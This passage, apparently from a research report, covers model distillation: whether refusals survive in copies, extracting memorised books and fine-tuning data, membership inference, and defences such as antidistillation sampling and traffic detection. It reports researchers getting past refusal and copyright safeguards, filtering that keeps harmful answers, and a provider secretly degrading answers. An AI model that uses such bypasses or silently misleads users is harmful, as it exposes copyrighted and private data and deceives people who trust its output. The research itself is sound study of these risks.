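A rival with its own base model therefore has little reason to expect strong hidden traits from number sequences. Ordinary prose may carry more. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text, which leaves more room for meaning than numbers do. (If such traces are reliable enough, they could also help to identify a student's teacher.)

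### Whether refusals survive

Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies build against uses such as developing bioweapons. Official warnings about distillation rely partly on this claim, but Anthropic published no measurements to support it.

Because distillation copies behaviour, a student trained on the answers of a teacher that refuses to help with weapons should learn to refuse too. The student's base model should matter less here than in the number experiments, because the training data contains the refusals in plain words.

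Some experiments support this objection. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3% gain in safety when one of DeepSeek's distilled students trained on safety data from Qwen3-8B, a model from another family. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a teacher altered to refuse almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless requests. It reports that students trained by this teacher took on its safety features without refusing harmless requests too often. Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher could restore alignment in a misaligned model.

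But in these cases the researchers wanted the student to be safe. A rival chooses which prompts to send. The campaigns that Anthropic described mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, where a teacher seldom has a reason to refuse, so a student would see few refusals to learn from. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads through harmless prompts, and caution might too. However, their students shared the teacher's starting model, so a rival's student would probably pick up much less.

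The rival also chooses which answers to keep. Suppose 10,000 of its prompts ask for something harmful, and the teacher refuses 99% of them. A filter that keeps only complete solutions will discard the 9,900 refusals and keep the 100 harmful answers, so every harmful request left in the data is paired with an answer. This can happen unintentionally, because a program that checks for correct solutions rejects refusals along with failed attempts.

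Finally, the rival can train the student further, which can change how often it refuses. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student of R1 with two versions that other developers had tuned for safety. The tuning made the student better at refusing harmful requests that it had to piece together from a long text. It also raised the share of harmless prompts that the student refused from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other. Safety training can also weaken reasoning. *ThinkSafe* reports a notable loss whenever a model trained on another model family's safety data, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a substantial loss from training on short, standard refusals. A company competing on reasoning scores may therefore decide against such training.

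Even a student that learns to refuse may refuse less reliably than its teacher. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examines students that still gave harmful answers after training on a teacher's safety reasoning, mainly because some traces showed the teacher wavering over whether to help. These traces contain nothing harmful, so safety filters tend to miss them, and the student learns to waver too. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether an 8-billion-weight student of R1 refused depended largely on the first sentence of its reasoning, while in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests that distillation may copy the form of deliberation without its full function, but this is uncertain because the two models differ in many other ways.

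To measure how much safety a copy loses, researchers would have to give the same harmful prompts to the teacher, the student and the student's base model. If the student complied more often than its base model, distillation would have made it less safe. If it complied less often than the base model but more often than the teacher, it would have picked up some of the teacher's tendency to refuse. They would also need harmless prompts, which *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) includes, because a model that refused everything would look safe. The *SafeSteer* test on harmless requests covered all three models, but none of the results above compares all three on harmful ones. The results show that refusals can pass to a student and that a distiller can easily leave them out, but they don't measure how much safety is lost in the copies that Anthropic warns about.

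### Safeguards outside the weights

Some safeguards operate outside the model's weights, so no copy can inherit them. For example, a provider can check who its customers are and run classifiers, which are separate programs that look for misuse in the traffic. A rival that runs a copy on its own servers has neither safeguard unless it builds its own. Anthropic also uses both methods to counter distillation.

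Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and a classifier blocks 90% of the harmful answers that remain. One harmful request in a hundred then gets an answer. A copy that refused as often but had no classifier would answer ten in a hundred. If the copy had learned only half of the refusals, it would answer 55. The rival that made the copy could add a classifier, but if it published the weights, anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the classifier.

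## Tests that recover a model's training data

A teacher's answers can pass on pieces of its training text as well as its habits. Language models memorise some passages of their training data, meaning they can reproduce them word for word or nearly so. The weights must hold these passages in some form, because the model has no other source for them. Recovering them through the model's outputs is called data extraction. It matters to people whose personal details appear in the training text, to authors, and to companies that keep their training examples secret.

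### Measuring memorisation

In the usual test, researchers take a 100-token passage from a document in the training data. They give the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and let it continue with the most likely token at each step. If the model's next 50 tokens match the document exactly, they count the passage as memorised.

This gives a yes or no, but API customers mostly receive random draws, so it also matters how often a passage would appear. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability of the exact continuation:

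p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where each factor is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If every factor is 90%, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, and about one attempt in 200 will reproduce the passage. If every factor is 50%, the chance is about one in a quadrillion. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give the correct tokens about 87% each on average. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights reached 35%, so three attempts would usually be enough.

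A match can also occur without memorisation, since any good model will continue "1, 2, 3, 4" correctly. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that researchers should run the same test on similar text that the model can't have seen, and claim extraction only when the probability is higher than predictability alone would explain. Cooper and colleagues tried their method on books published after the models' training ended. In one 2025 novel, no passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Their 0.1% threshold is therefore cautious, and their figures probably understate how much the models had memorised.

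### From short passages to whole books

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published an early demonstration of data extraction in 2021. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises early evidence that outsiders who could only query a model recovered hundreds of exact passages, including rare and sensitive ones. Later work found that memorisation increases with model size and with the number of times a passage appears in the training data.

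Chatbots are harder to test because they reply to a prefix instead of continuing it. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got around this in ChatGPT with prompts unrelated to the passages they recovered. They counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row exactly matched a large collection of likely training text. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters, or a couple of printed pages.

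Both studies collected whatever passages the models produced. Cooper and colleagues instead measured how much 14 open models had memorised of 200 specific books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. The 3,000 or so experiments took 394 GPU days, or about three GPU hours each.

A model's average rate of memorisation was a poor guide to how much of any one book it had memorised. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages that it had at least a 1% chance of generating covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. Coverage of the same *Harry Potter* novel was 25% for an older LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, and almost none for Pythia, with 12 billion. Given only the first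 few words, Llama 3.1 generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book.

Cooper and colleagues could run Llama on their own machines and control how it chose each token. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether customers could recover books through commercial APIs, which returned only text. They supplied a short opening from a book, then repeatedly asked for more. Their score counts only blocks of at least 100 words that match the book almost exactly and come in the right order. The table shows the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel.

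| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest matching block | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok continued the opening when simply asked, but in early trials a safeguard against reciting copyrighted material stopped Gemini's API from returning text partway through, and Ahmed and colleagues had to work around it. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused to continue even the opening until the researchers got around their safeguards. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mostly reported the best run.

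*Harry Potter* was also an unusually easy target. The team tried 13 books, most of them chosen because Llama had memorised them heavily, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude produced nearly complete copies of four books, two of them still in copyright in the United States. As a control, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and recovered nothing.

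GPT-4.1 scored low partly because of its refusals. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more of the text by starting again at each chapter and retrying after refusals. A model can refuse to reproduce a passage that is still stored in its weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) reports that fine-tuning made three production models reproduce up to 85–90% of some books, although *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* appears to list this work among studies that overstate extraction.

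### The examples used after pretraining

Many developers regard the examples they wrote or selected for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as a competitive asset. Rivals can't buy these examples, unlike a famous novel, which sells for much less than $120.

A model may reveal some of these examples because developers wrap each conversation in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Developers normally introduce these markers only after pretraining. In 2024 Zhangchen Xu and colleagues used the template to generate training data, with a method called Magpie. They gave a chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model wrote a request that a user might make. It could then answer that request, completing a training example without any human prompt. Xu and colleagues suspected that some of the requests came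 from the model's own training data, but left the question open.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues answered it in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), using models whose training data are public. They generated a million samples in this way with OLMo 2, a model with 13 billion weights, and searched the model's 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each sample.

The result depended heavily on how they measured closeness. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from one gives a similarity score. Suppose the training data contain the first question below and the model writes the second:

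- Which is even? (A) 111 (B) 333 (C) 4
- Which is even? (A) 999 (B) 777 (C) 4

Six of the 36 characters differ, so the similarity is 1 − 6/36, or 0.83. Researchers often require at least 0.9, so they wouldn't count the second question as memorised. But the two questions are practically interchangeable for training a student model.

Barbero and colleagues therefore used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One real pair of multiple-choice questions, which differed mainly in the wrong options, scored 0.70 by Levenshtein similarity and 0.99 by embeddings. By a conservative estimate, string matching would have found at most a tenth of what the embeddings found.

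The embedding measure has the opposite weakness, since it can count a new question as a copy just because it follows a common pattern. Barbero and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.95 by reading examples, so the tenfold figure depends partly on their judgment. The right measure also depends on what someone wants to protect. A credit card number with one wrong digit is useless to a thief, but a maths problem with different numbers still teaches a student the same skill.

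The researchers also recovered questions used to train another model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, with reinforcement learning, including some word for word. This surprised them because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to reproduce the questions. But the probability that the model assigned to some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during training, and the researchers don't explain why.

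Barbero and colleagues tested how useful the extracted data were by fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted examples, after filtering them with Gemini. They also trained a copy on the original examples.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 61.2% | 60.5% |
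| IFE, following instructions | 66.2% | 50.3% |
| Average of all eight tests | 50.9% | 49.7% |

The extracted data worked almost as well as the original dataset overall, except for following instructions. These scores don't measure how much of the original dataset the team recovered, because newly invented examples from a good teacher can also train a student well. The matches with the training data are better evidence of recovery.

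Providers of closed models apply the chat template on their own servers, so a customer can't use this method on those models directly. But customers' prompts often resemble fine-tuning examples, and a model may answer them with something close to the response it learned. Barbero and colleagues infer that distillation partly trains the student on the teacher's original examples. If so, a rival could benefit from a company's private dataset without identifying which answers came from it.

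### Clues in released weights

When a developer publishes its student model's weights, outsiders have another way to investigate the training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for an investigator who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The method uses gradients to search a large public collection of text for the best substitutes for the unknown training data.

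They tested the substitutes by training new models on them. On AG News, a task that sorts news articles by topic, a model trained on randomly chosen texts scored 65%, one trained on the selected texts 80%, and the benchmark to match was 88%. The selection therefore closed 65% of the gap. For a model fine-tuned on web documents, it reduced perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the model they were trying to match. (Perplexity is a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better.)

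The method works even when the public collection contains none of the actual training texts, because it selects texts that have a similar effect on the weights. It can suggest what kind of data a developer used, but it doesn't recover private documents. It also requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which are available when someone fine-tunes an open base model and publishes the result, as is the case for many distilled students.

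### Private data in a student

Developers have sometimes proposed distillation as a way to protect privacy. A hospital could train a teacher model on patients' records, use it to label harmless public data, and release only a student model trained on the labeled data rather than on the records.

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* using membership inference, an attempt to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If the hospital's records all came from cancer patients, for example, knowing that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

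The method trains many comparison models, half with the example and half without it, and compares the scores the two groups give it. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 4 in models trained with the example and 2 in the others. If the model under investigation gives a score of 3.5, that score is about 2.7 times as likely if the model was trained on the example than if it was not.

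In the strongest version of the attack, the researchers trained a new teacher and distilled a new student for each comparison. The attack was less accurate on average against the student than against the teacher, but for many examples it worked almost as well. One target was a picture of a red parrot in the teacher's training set. Using predictions on ten other pictures, the researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on the parrot, where guessing would give 50%. Only two of the ten pictures showed birds. Most of the others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to mistake them for birds.

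These were small models, and the attack needed at least a hundred comparison models, which would be extremely expensive for a large language model. Other work suggests that the problem extends beyond images. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) found that attacks on teacher and student language models had similar overall accuracy, but that students protected the actual training examples less well. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) found that when a teacher received private records to help it guide a student during on-policy distillation, the student's answers could reveal which records the teacher had received.

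Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, reported a more reassuring result. They fine-tuned a large teacher on a million passages of web text and trained a small student to match its probabilities on the same passages. For comparison, they trained another small model on those passages in the ordinary way. The table shows how many passages each model reproduced exactly in the 50-token test.

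| Model family | Teacher | Small model, ordinary training | Small model, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| OLMo 2 | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen3 | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

Among the Pythia models, the teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model hadn't, and the distilled student memorised only 18 of them. Borkar and colleagues attribute this to the soft targets. Ordinary training pushes a model to give a high probability to the exact next word, even an unpredictable one such as a stranger's surname. A distilled student that can't match the teacher's confidence can spread its probability over several words. The student therefore memorised mostly repetitive, predictable text.

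The two sets of results are compatible because Borkar and colleagues counted passages that a model could recite in full, while Jagielski and colleagues looked for any trace of an example. A student may be unable to recite a record and still behave slightly differently because its teacher trained on it. Raising the temperature in distillation had opposite effects in the two studies, reducing recitation but making membership slightly easier to infer. A hospital could also halve the average risk to its patients' records while leaving some of those records as exposed as before.

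The kind of distillation also affects what a student inherits. The form available to API customers is training only on text that the teacher has written. When Borkar and colleagues trained the Pythia student this way, it memorised as much overall as the student trained on probabilities, but it inherited 50 of the teacher's own memorised passages, compared with 18 for the other student. A 2025 study of machine translation by Verna Dankers and Vikas Raunak likewise found that students trained on a teacher's translations usually inherited what the teacher had memorised.

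Even so, an outsider's copy would probably pick up fewer of the teacher's training passages than these experiments suggest. Borkar and colleagues prompted the teacher with the first 50 tokens of each training passage, which an outsider wouldn't normally have for private documents. Prompts about programming or mathematics are unlikely to bring out someone's medical record, although they may bring out the teacher's fine-tuning examples on those subjects.

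A developer distilling its own model can reduce the risk further by removing the passages that a student is likely to memorise. Borkar and colleagues could identify these in advance almost perfectly from how well the teacher predicted a passage and how well the text compressed. When they removed the 706 passages that the student had memorised and repeated the distillation, the new student memorised only four others. A provider can't do this for an outsider's student, because it doesn't control the outsider's training set. It has to protect the data while training the teacher, for example with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the model.

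## Experiments with defences against distillation

Distillation is hard for a provider to stop because an answer that helps a customer also helps a student model. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a request for a mathematical proof. A researcher and a distiller who wants to train a model to prove theorems both need every step, so leaving some out makes the proof less useful to both.

Providers can withhold information, such as log-probabilities or the reasoning trace. They can alter the model's answers so that a student model learns less from them, which researchers call output perturbation. They can also restrict access by checking customers' identities, analysing their traffic and limiting their usage.

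### Withholding or altering answers

Providers can often withhold API features without changing the model's answers. Besides restricting log-probabilities, some have removed prefilling, which lets a customer write the first words of a response and have the model continue it. According to Libon and colleagues, DeepSeek's API supports prefilling, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

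Changing the answer affects customers more directly. Jiang's comparison of students trained with and without the written working was part of the DistillGuard experiments, which covered nine defences. The other eight were paraphrasing at three strengths, wrong answers at three rates and two length limits. The table shows the strongest version of each. HumanEval+ is a set of 164 Python problems, and MT-Bench is a set of conversational questions that a model grades from 1 to 10. The last column shows the share of its own score that the teacher lost when the same defence was applied to its answers, which measures how much the defence harms honest customers.

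| Defence | Student, MATH500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Student, MT-Bench | Teacher's loss, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 24% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 84% |

Jiang concluded that defences of this kind are generally insufficient. Paraphrasing the teacher's answers had no consistent effect on the student. Giving wrong answers cut the teacher's mathematics score by 24% and the student's by less than 2%, so it hurt customers far more than the distiller. Removing the working from answers was the only defence that did much damage to the student, and it did so only in mathematics.

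Removing the working also cut the teacher's own score from 78.4% to 12.6%. This is surprising, because deleting the working from a finished response shouldn't change the final answer. The program that removed the working may have deleted many answers too. If so, the student's low score partly reflects damaged training data.

The experiments may make the other defences look weaker than they are, because the student may have had little to gain from the teacher, which would leave little for a defence to prevent. On the other hand, Jiang's distiller used every answer unchanged, while a real one could check the mathematics, run the code and discard the wrong answers.

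### Antidistillation sampling

Antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, favours words that would make a student model worse, whereas paraphrasing changes a text without regard to what a student would learn from it. The provider doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so it uses its own model, the proxy student, as a stand-in. It measures the proxy's loss on a task it wants to protect, such as mathematics, and computes the gradient g, the direction of change in the proxy's weights that raises this loss fastest.

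When the teacher is about to write a token, the provider gives each candidate y a harm score:

Δ(y) = [log p₊(y) − log p₋(y)] / (2ε).

Here p₊(y) is the probability that the proxy gives to y after its weights move by a small step εg, and p₋(y) is the probability after they move by −εg instead. The score is positive if y becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse at the task.

Training on tokens with high scores should also make a student similar to the proxy worse at the task. A training step of size η that makes y more likely moves the proxy's weights by η∇log p(y), where p(y) is the proxy's ordinary probability for y. This changes the loss by about η times g · ∇log p(y). Δ(y) estimates g · ∇log p(y), the rate at which log p(y) rises as the weights move along g, so training on a token with a high score should increase the loss.

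The teacher then draws its next token with probability

p̃(y) ∝ exp( log p_T(y)/τ + λ · Δ(y) ),

where p_T(y) is the teacher's ordinary probability for y, τ is the temperature and λ is the strength of the defence. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary sampling. The scores take two runs of the proxy for every token, which adds to the cost of each answer.

Suppose that τ is 1 and the teacher can continue a solution with "so", "thus" or the nonsensical "palest". With invented harm scores, the probabilities change as follows.

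| Next token | Harm score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0 | 90.0% | 80.2% | 53.2% |
| thus | 10 | 9.0% | 13.2% | 14.5% |
| palest | 40 | 1.0% | 6.6% | 32.3% |

The effect is much smaller where the teacher gives one next word nearly all the probability. If "so" started at 99.9% and "palest" at 0.01%, a strength of 0.1 would raise "palest" to only about 0.5%. In real answers, Libon and colleagues often found irrelevant words at the start of a trace and between paragraphs. Some answers also ended in long repetitions of nonsense.

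The original results for antidistillation sampling are on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. At a strength that lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, the student's accuracy fell by about 40%, to below its level before distillation. Raising the sampling temperature instead, until the teacher lost as much accuracy, hardly affected the student. Antidistillation sampling therefore did more than make the teacher worse, but few customers would accept a 20-point loss of accuracy.

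Two later defences make their changes at other stages. DOGe (2025) fine-tunes the teacher so that its ordinary outputs are bad training data. Trace rewriting (2026) leaves the teacher unchanged and has a model rewrite each finished answer, using a prompt optimised to make the text less useful to a student.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared all three defences. The teacher was a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, and the students started from one with 7 billion. Each distiller could send 1,000 queries. The first trained its student directly on the teacher's answers. The second also trained its student to prefer the teacher's answers to the student's own. The third began with a few questions and generated many more, including follow-ups to the teacher's answers.

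Antidistillation sampling lowered the performance of the student trained on generated questions but had little effect on the other two students. DOGe's results were similarly mixed. Trace rewriting reduced performance more consistently, but only modestly. A provider can't choose which method a distiller uses, so a defence that works against only one method offers limited protection.

### Distillers who adapt

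The original test of antidistillation sampling assumed a distiller who asked each question once and trained on whatever came back. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies what the distiller can do. They propose three things to specify:

- The query budget is the total number of requests the distiller can send.
- The data budget is the number of different prompts the distiller has.
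- The interface profile describes what the API accepts and returns, for example whether it allows prefilling or summarises reasoning traces.

A repeat of the original experiment used the same 5,231 GSM8K prompts. The teacher was a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and the new student was a 3-billion-weight Llama model. The experiment focused on five strengths of the defence at which the teacher still answered at least 70% of questions correctly.

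Their first change was to delete repetitions from the collected text, which requires no extra queries. This alone raised the student's accuracy above its level before distillation at all five strengths of the defence. In the original test, the stronger settings had left the student less accurate than before distillation.

They then increased the query budget while keeping the prompts the same, so that the distiller could ask again after a wrong answer. With two queries per prompt on average, the student recovered almost all its lost accuracy at the three weakest settings.

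A provider would find it hard to prevent these repeated questions, because honest customers also have to ask again when an answer is wrong. If the teacher answered every question correctly 70% of the time, a customer would need 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts on average. A distiller allowed the same average could send about 7,500 queries for 5,231 prompts. The real number is higher, because some questions need many attempts. Libon and colleagues call this allowance the matched-utility budget. At the stronger settings, this budget was enough to recover nearly all the lost accuracy.

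Finally, they gave the distiller access to prefilling. Prefilling a single ordinary word at the start of each answer raised the student's accuracy by about five more points. With larger query budgets, the student then did almost as well at all five strengths as one trained on undefended answers. The prefilled word made the teacher more certain of how to continue, and the harm scores change its choice less often when it is certain. A provider that used antidistillation sampling but still offered prefilling could therefore greatly overestimate its protection.

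These experiments cover only one defence, one small student and school mathematics, and Libon and colleagues weren't looking for the strongest possible attack. Libon and colleagues also cite work by Youssef Allouah and colleagues, in which the student gave more weight to the answers it learned most from. It too learned much more from defended answers than earlier tests had suggested.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

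Researchers usually test a student model as soon as distillation ends. A company building a competitive model would probably train it further with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1. Javaheri and colleagues therefore tested antidistillation sampling before and after this extra training.

The students were a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. Both teachers were larger Qwen models. The defence's low setting reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10% of its original level, the mild setting by 30%, and the high setting by 86%. The table gives the students' average scores on three mathematics tests: GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH500. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

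| Training data | Qwen before RL | Qwen after RL | Llama before RL | Llama after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended answers | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low setting | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild setting | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High setting | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

Before reinforcement learning, the mild setting had lowered the Qwen student's score by more than seven points, but afterwards the gap was gone. A provider that looked only at the earlier scores would have thought the defence worked.

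However, the Qwen student that skipped distillation also reached 40.3%. Distillation had added almost nothing to the student's average score, so the defence had little to remove. The Minerva test gives better evidence because distillation raised the student's final score there from 36.9% to 39.4%. The defence's low and mild settings reduced that score only slightly, to 39.3% and 39.2%.

The Llama student gained more from distillation, and for this student the defence worked. Undefended answers raised its final score by 3.6 points, but answers from the low and mild settings left it with a lower score than no distillation. The experiments therefore show that reinforcement learning can undo the defence, but not that it always does. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the defence may simply have made the teacher worse. They also doubt that a provider would accept even a 10% loss of accuracy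 in its own product.

### Summaries in place of reasoning traces

Javaheri and colleagues tested how much protection a provider gains by returning summaries instead of full reasoning traces. They had a small model write a full solution from each summary, then trained a student on these rebuilt traces. The rebuilt traces had to be as useful for training as the hidden ones, but they didn't have to match them.

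They first tried this with an open 14-billion-weight Qwen model as the teacher, whose full traces they could use for comparison. The student was the 3-billion-weight Llama model. These are its scores after distillation and reinforcement learning.

| Training before RL | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Rebuilt traces | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |

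On the two harder tests, the student trained on rebuilt traces scored about as well as the one trained on full traces. On GSM8K it scored 12 points lower, and lower than a student with no distillation. A second round of distillation and reinforcement learning on harder questions removed the gap on GSM8K, where the student with rebuilt traces then scored 49.0%, compared with 48.4% for the student with full traces. However, it fell about two points behind on each of the harder tests.

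When the small model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, training on those solutions brought no gain on the harder tests, so the useful information came from the teacher. Training on the summaries themselves brought no lasting gain either, so the student evidently needed that information in the form of a worked solution.

Javaheri and colleagues then tested three commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. In August 2026, researchers had shown a method for recovering hidden traces from several providers, which have since begun to block it. The method gave Javaheri and colleagues full traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini, and the rebuilt traces again led to final scores similar to those from the full traces. They had no full traces from Gemini.

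All these results come from small student models and mathematics problems, and the benefit depended on the student. With Qwen2.5 students, full traces, rebuilt traces and no distillation all led to the same scores after reinforcement learning. The researchers expect rebuilt traces to work for agents too, but they haven't tested this. A summary of a long programming session may leave out more of what a student needs than a summary of a short calculation does.

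Summaries still make distillation more laborious. They can also stop a model from revealing passwords or other sensitive text that it repeats in its reasoning. But summaries informative enough for customers to follow the reasoning may also contain enough information to rebuild it.

### Preserved thinking

Hiding a trace is more complicated when a conversation has several turns, because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue. Anthropic's API returns this reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer's program sends back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users could make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. The API now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before each block are the same as when Claude produced it, and returns an error if they aren't.

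For Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule applies only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among them. The rule applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Honest developers also have reasons to edit earlier turns. A program that runs an agent for hours may replace old messages with a summary to save space, a technique called compaction. It may also insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. For example, a programming agent may have read 40 files when its developer's software shortens the record of the first 30. The API would now reject the edited conversation because Claude's reasoning about the remaining files followed the original record.

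The developer can have the affected blocks removed so that the request goes through, but Claude then continues without that reasoning and may have to repeat the work, which can use many more tokens. Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary solution. It offers its own features for compaction and for changing tools mid-conversation, both still in beta, but developers have to adapt their software to use them. Keeping conversations unchanged lets the API reuse earlier computation more often, which makes requests cheaper and faster. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own applications don't have to change anything.

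On four of the six models, the API also ties thinking blocks to the account that created them, or to accounts linked to it. This protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for distillers to continue their collected transcripts on new accounts after Anthropic bans the old ones.

Anthropic's announcement gives no figures on how much distillation the rule prevents. The rule protects only the hidden traces, not the answers and summaries that customers receive.

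### Checking customers and their traffic

A provider that can recognise distillers can cut them off instead of changing its answers. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors that examine queries in batches of 50 and compare them with ordinary traffic. Two flagged a distiller that generated its own questions, because its templates and follow-ups produced an unusual mix of queries. All three had trouble detecting a distiller that took questions from public datasets and real chatbot conversations, because most of its batches looked like ordinary use.

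False alarms are also a problem when distillers are a small minority. Suppose 24,000 of a provider's ten million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector flags 90% of those accounts and 5% of the others. It would catch 21,600 distillers' accounts and flag almost 499,000 honest ones. About one flagged account in 24 would belong to a distiller. The provider could investigate the flagged accounts, but it couldn't reasonably ban them all.

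Per-account query limits have a similar weakness, because a distiller can use many accounts. If a provider allowed 100 queries per account per day, a group with 600 accounts could collect 60,000 answers in a day, slightly more than the pool from which the s1 team chose its thousand examples. Lower limits would slow the group, but they would also affect customers who run agents or process large collections of documents.

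Some students may not need many answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a Llama student trained directly on the teacher's answers reached about the same accuracy with 100 answers as with 10,000, perhaps because it could already follow instructions and had little left to gain on those tests. This doesn't show that 100 answers would be enough to copy a leading model's skill in programming or research.

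Javaheri and colleagues think that providers should look for related queries across many accounts rather than judge each answer separately. This could also reveal customers who use a model to grade a student model's attempts, which changes to reasoning traces wouldn't prevent. The difficulty is linking the queries quickly enough. From the published reports, they infer that providers mostly recognise distillation campaigns after the fact, and queries spread over many accounts and locations are harder to link in time.

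Identity checks can make new accounts more expensive, which would strengthen both bans and limits. None of these experiments measures how well such checks work. Researchers can't easily simulate how much a company would spend on false identities or resellers.

Providers can also refuse requests across a whole subject. Javaheri and colleagues consider this reasonable for cybersecurity, where Claude Fable 5 blocks certain requests because of the risk of misuse. Blocking ordinary programming requests the same way would drive away the customers the provider wants to serve.

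### Answers altered in secret

A distiller who receives a refusal knows that the provider has noticed something, and can rephrase the request, change accounts or leave the refusal out of the training data. A secretly degraded answer gives no such warning and may also damage the student model.

Anthropic has used a related technique in Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Libon and colleagues, a leak of the tool's source code in 2026 revealed that the API could silently add descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. Anyone who recorded the sessions as training data would also record the effects of these false descriptions.

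Secret changes to answers are much harder to justify when they affect honest work. If a researcher asks a model to improve a training program and the provider deliberately makes the suggestions worse, the researcher may abandon the idea as bad, or publish a comparison that the provider has unknowingly distorted. Someone measuring how well the model does AI research would record too low a score. Checking every result might expose the problem, but a distiller can check results too, so the people most likely to be harmed are those who trust the answers.

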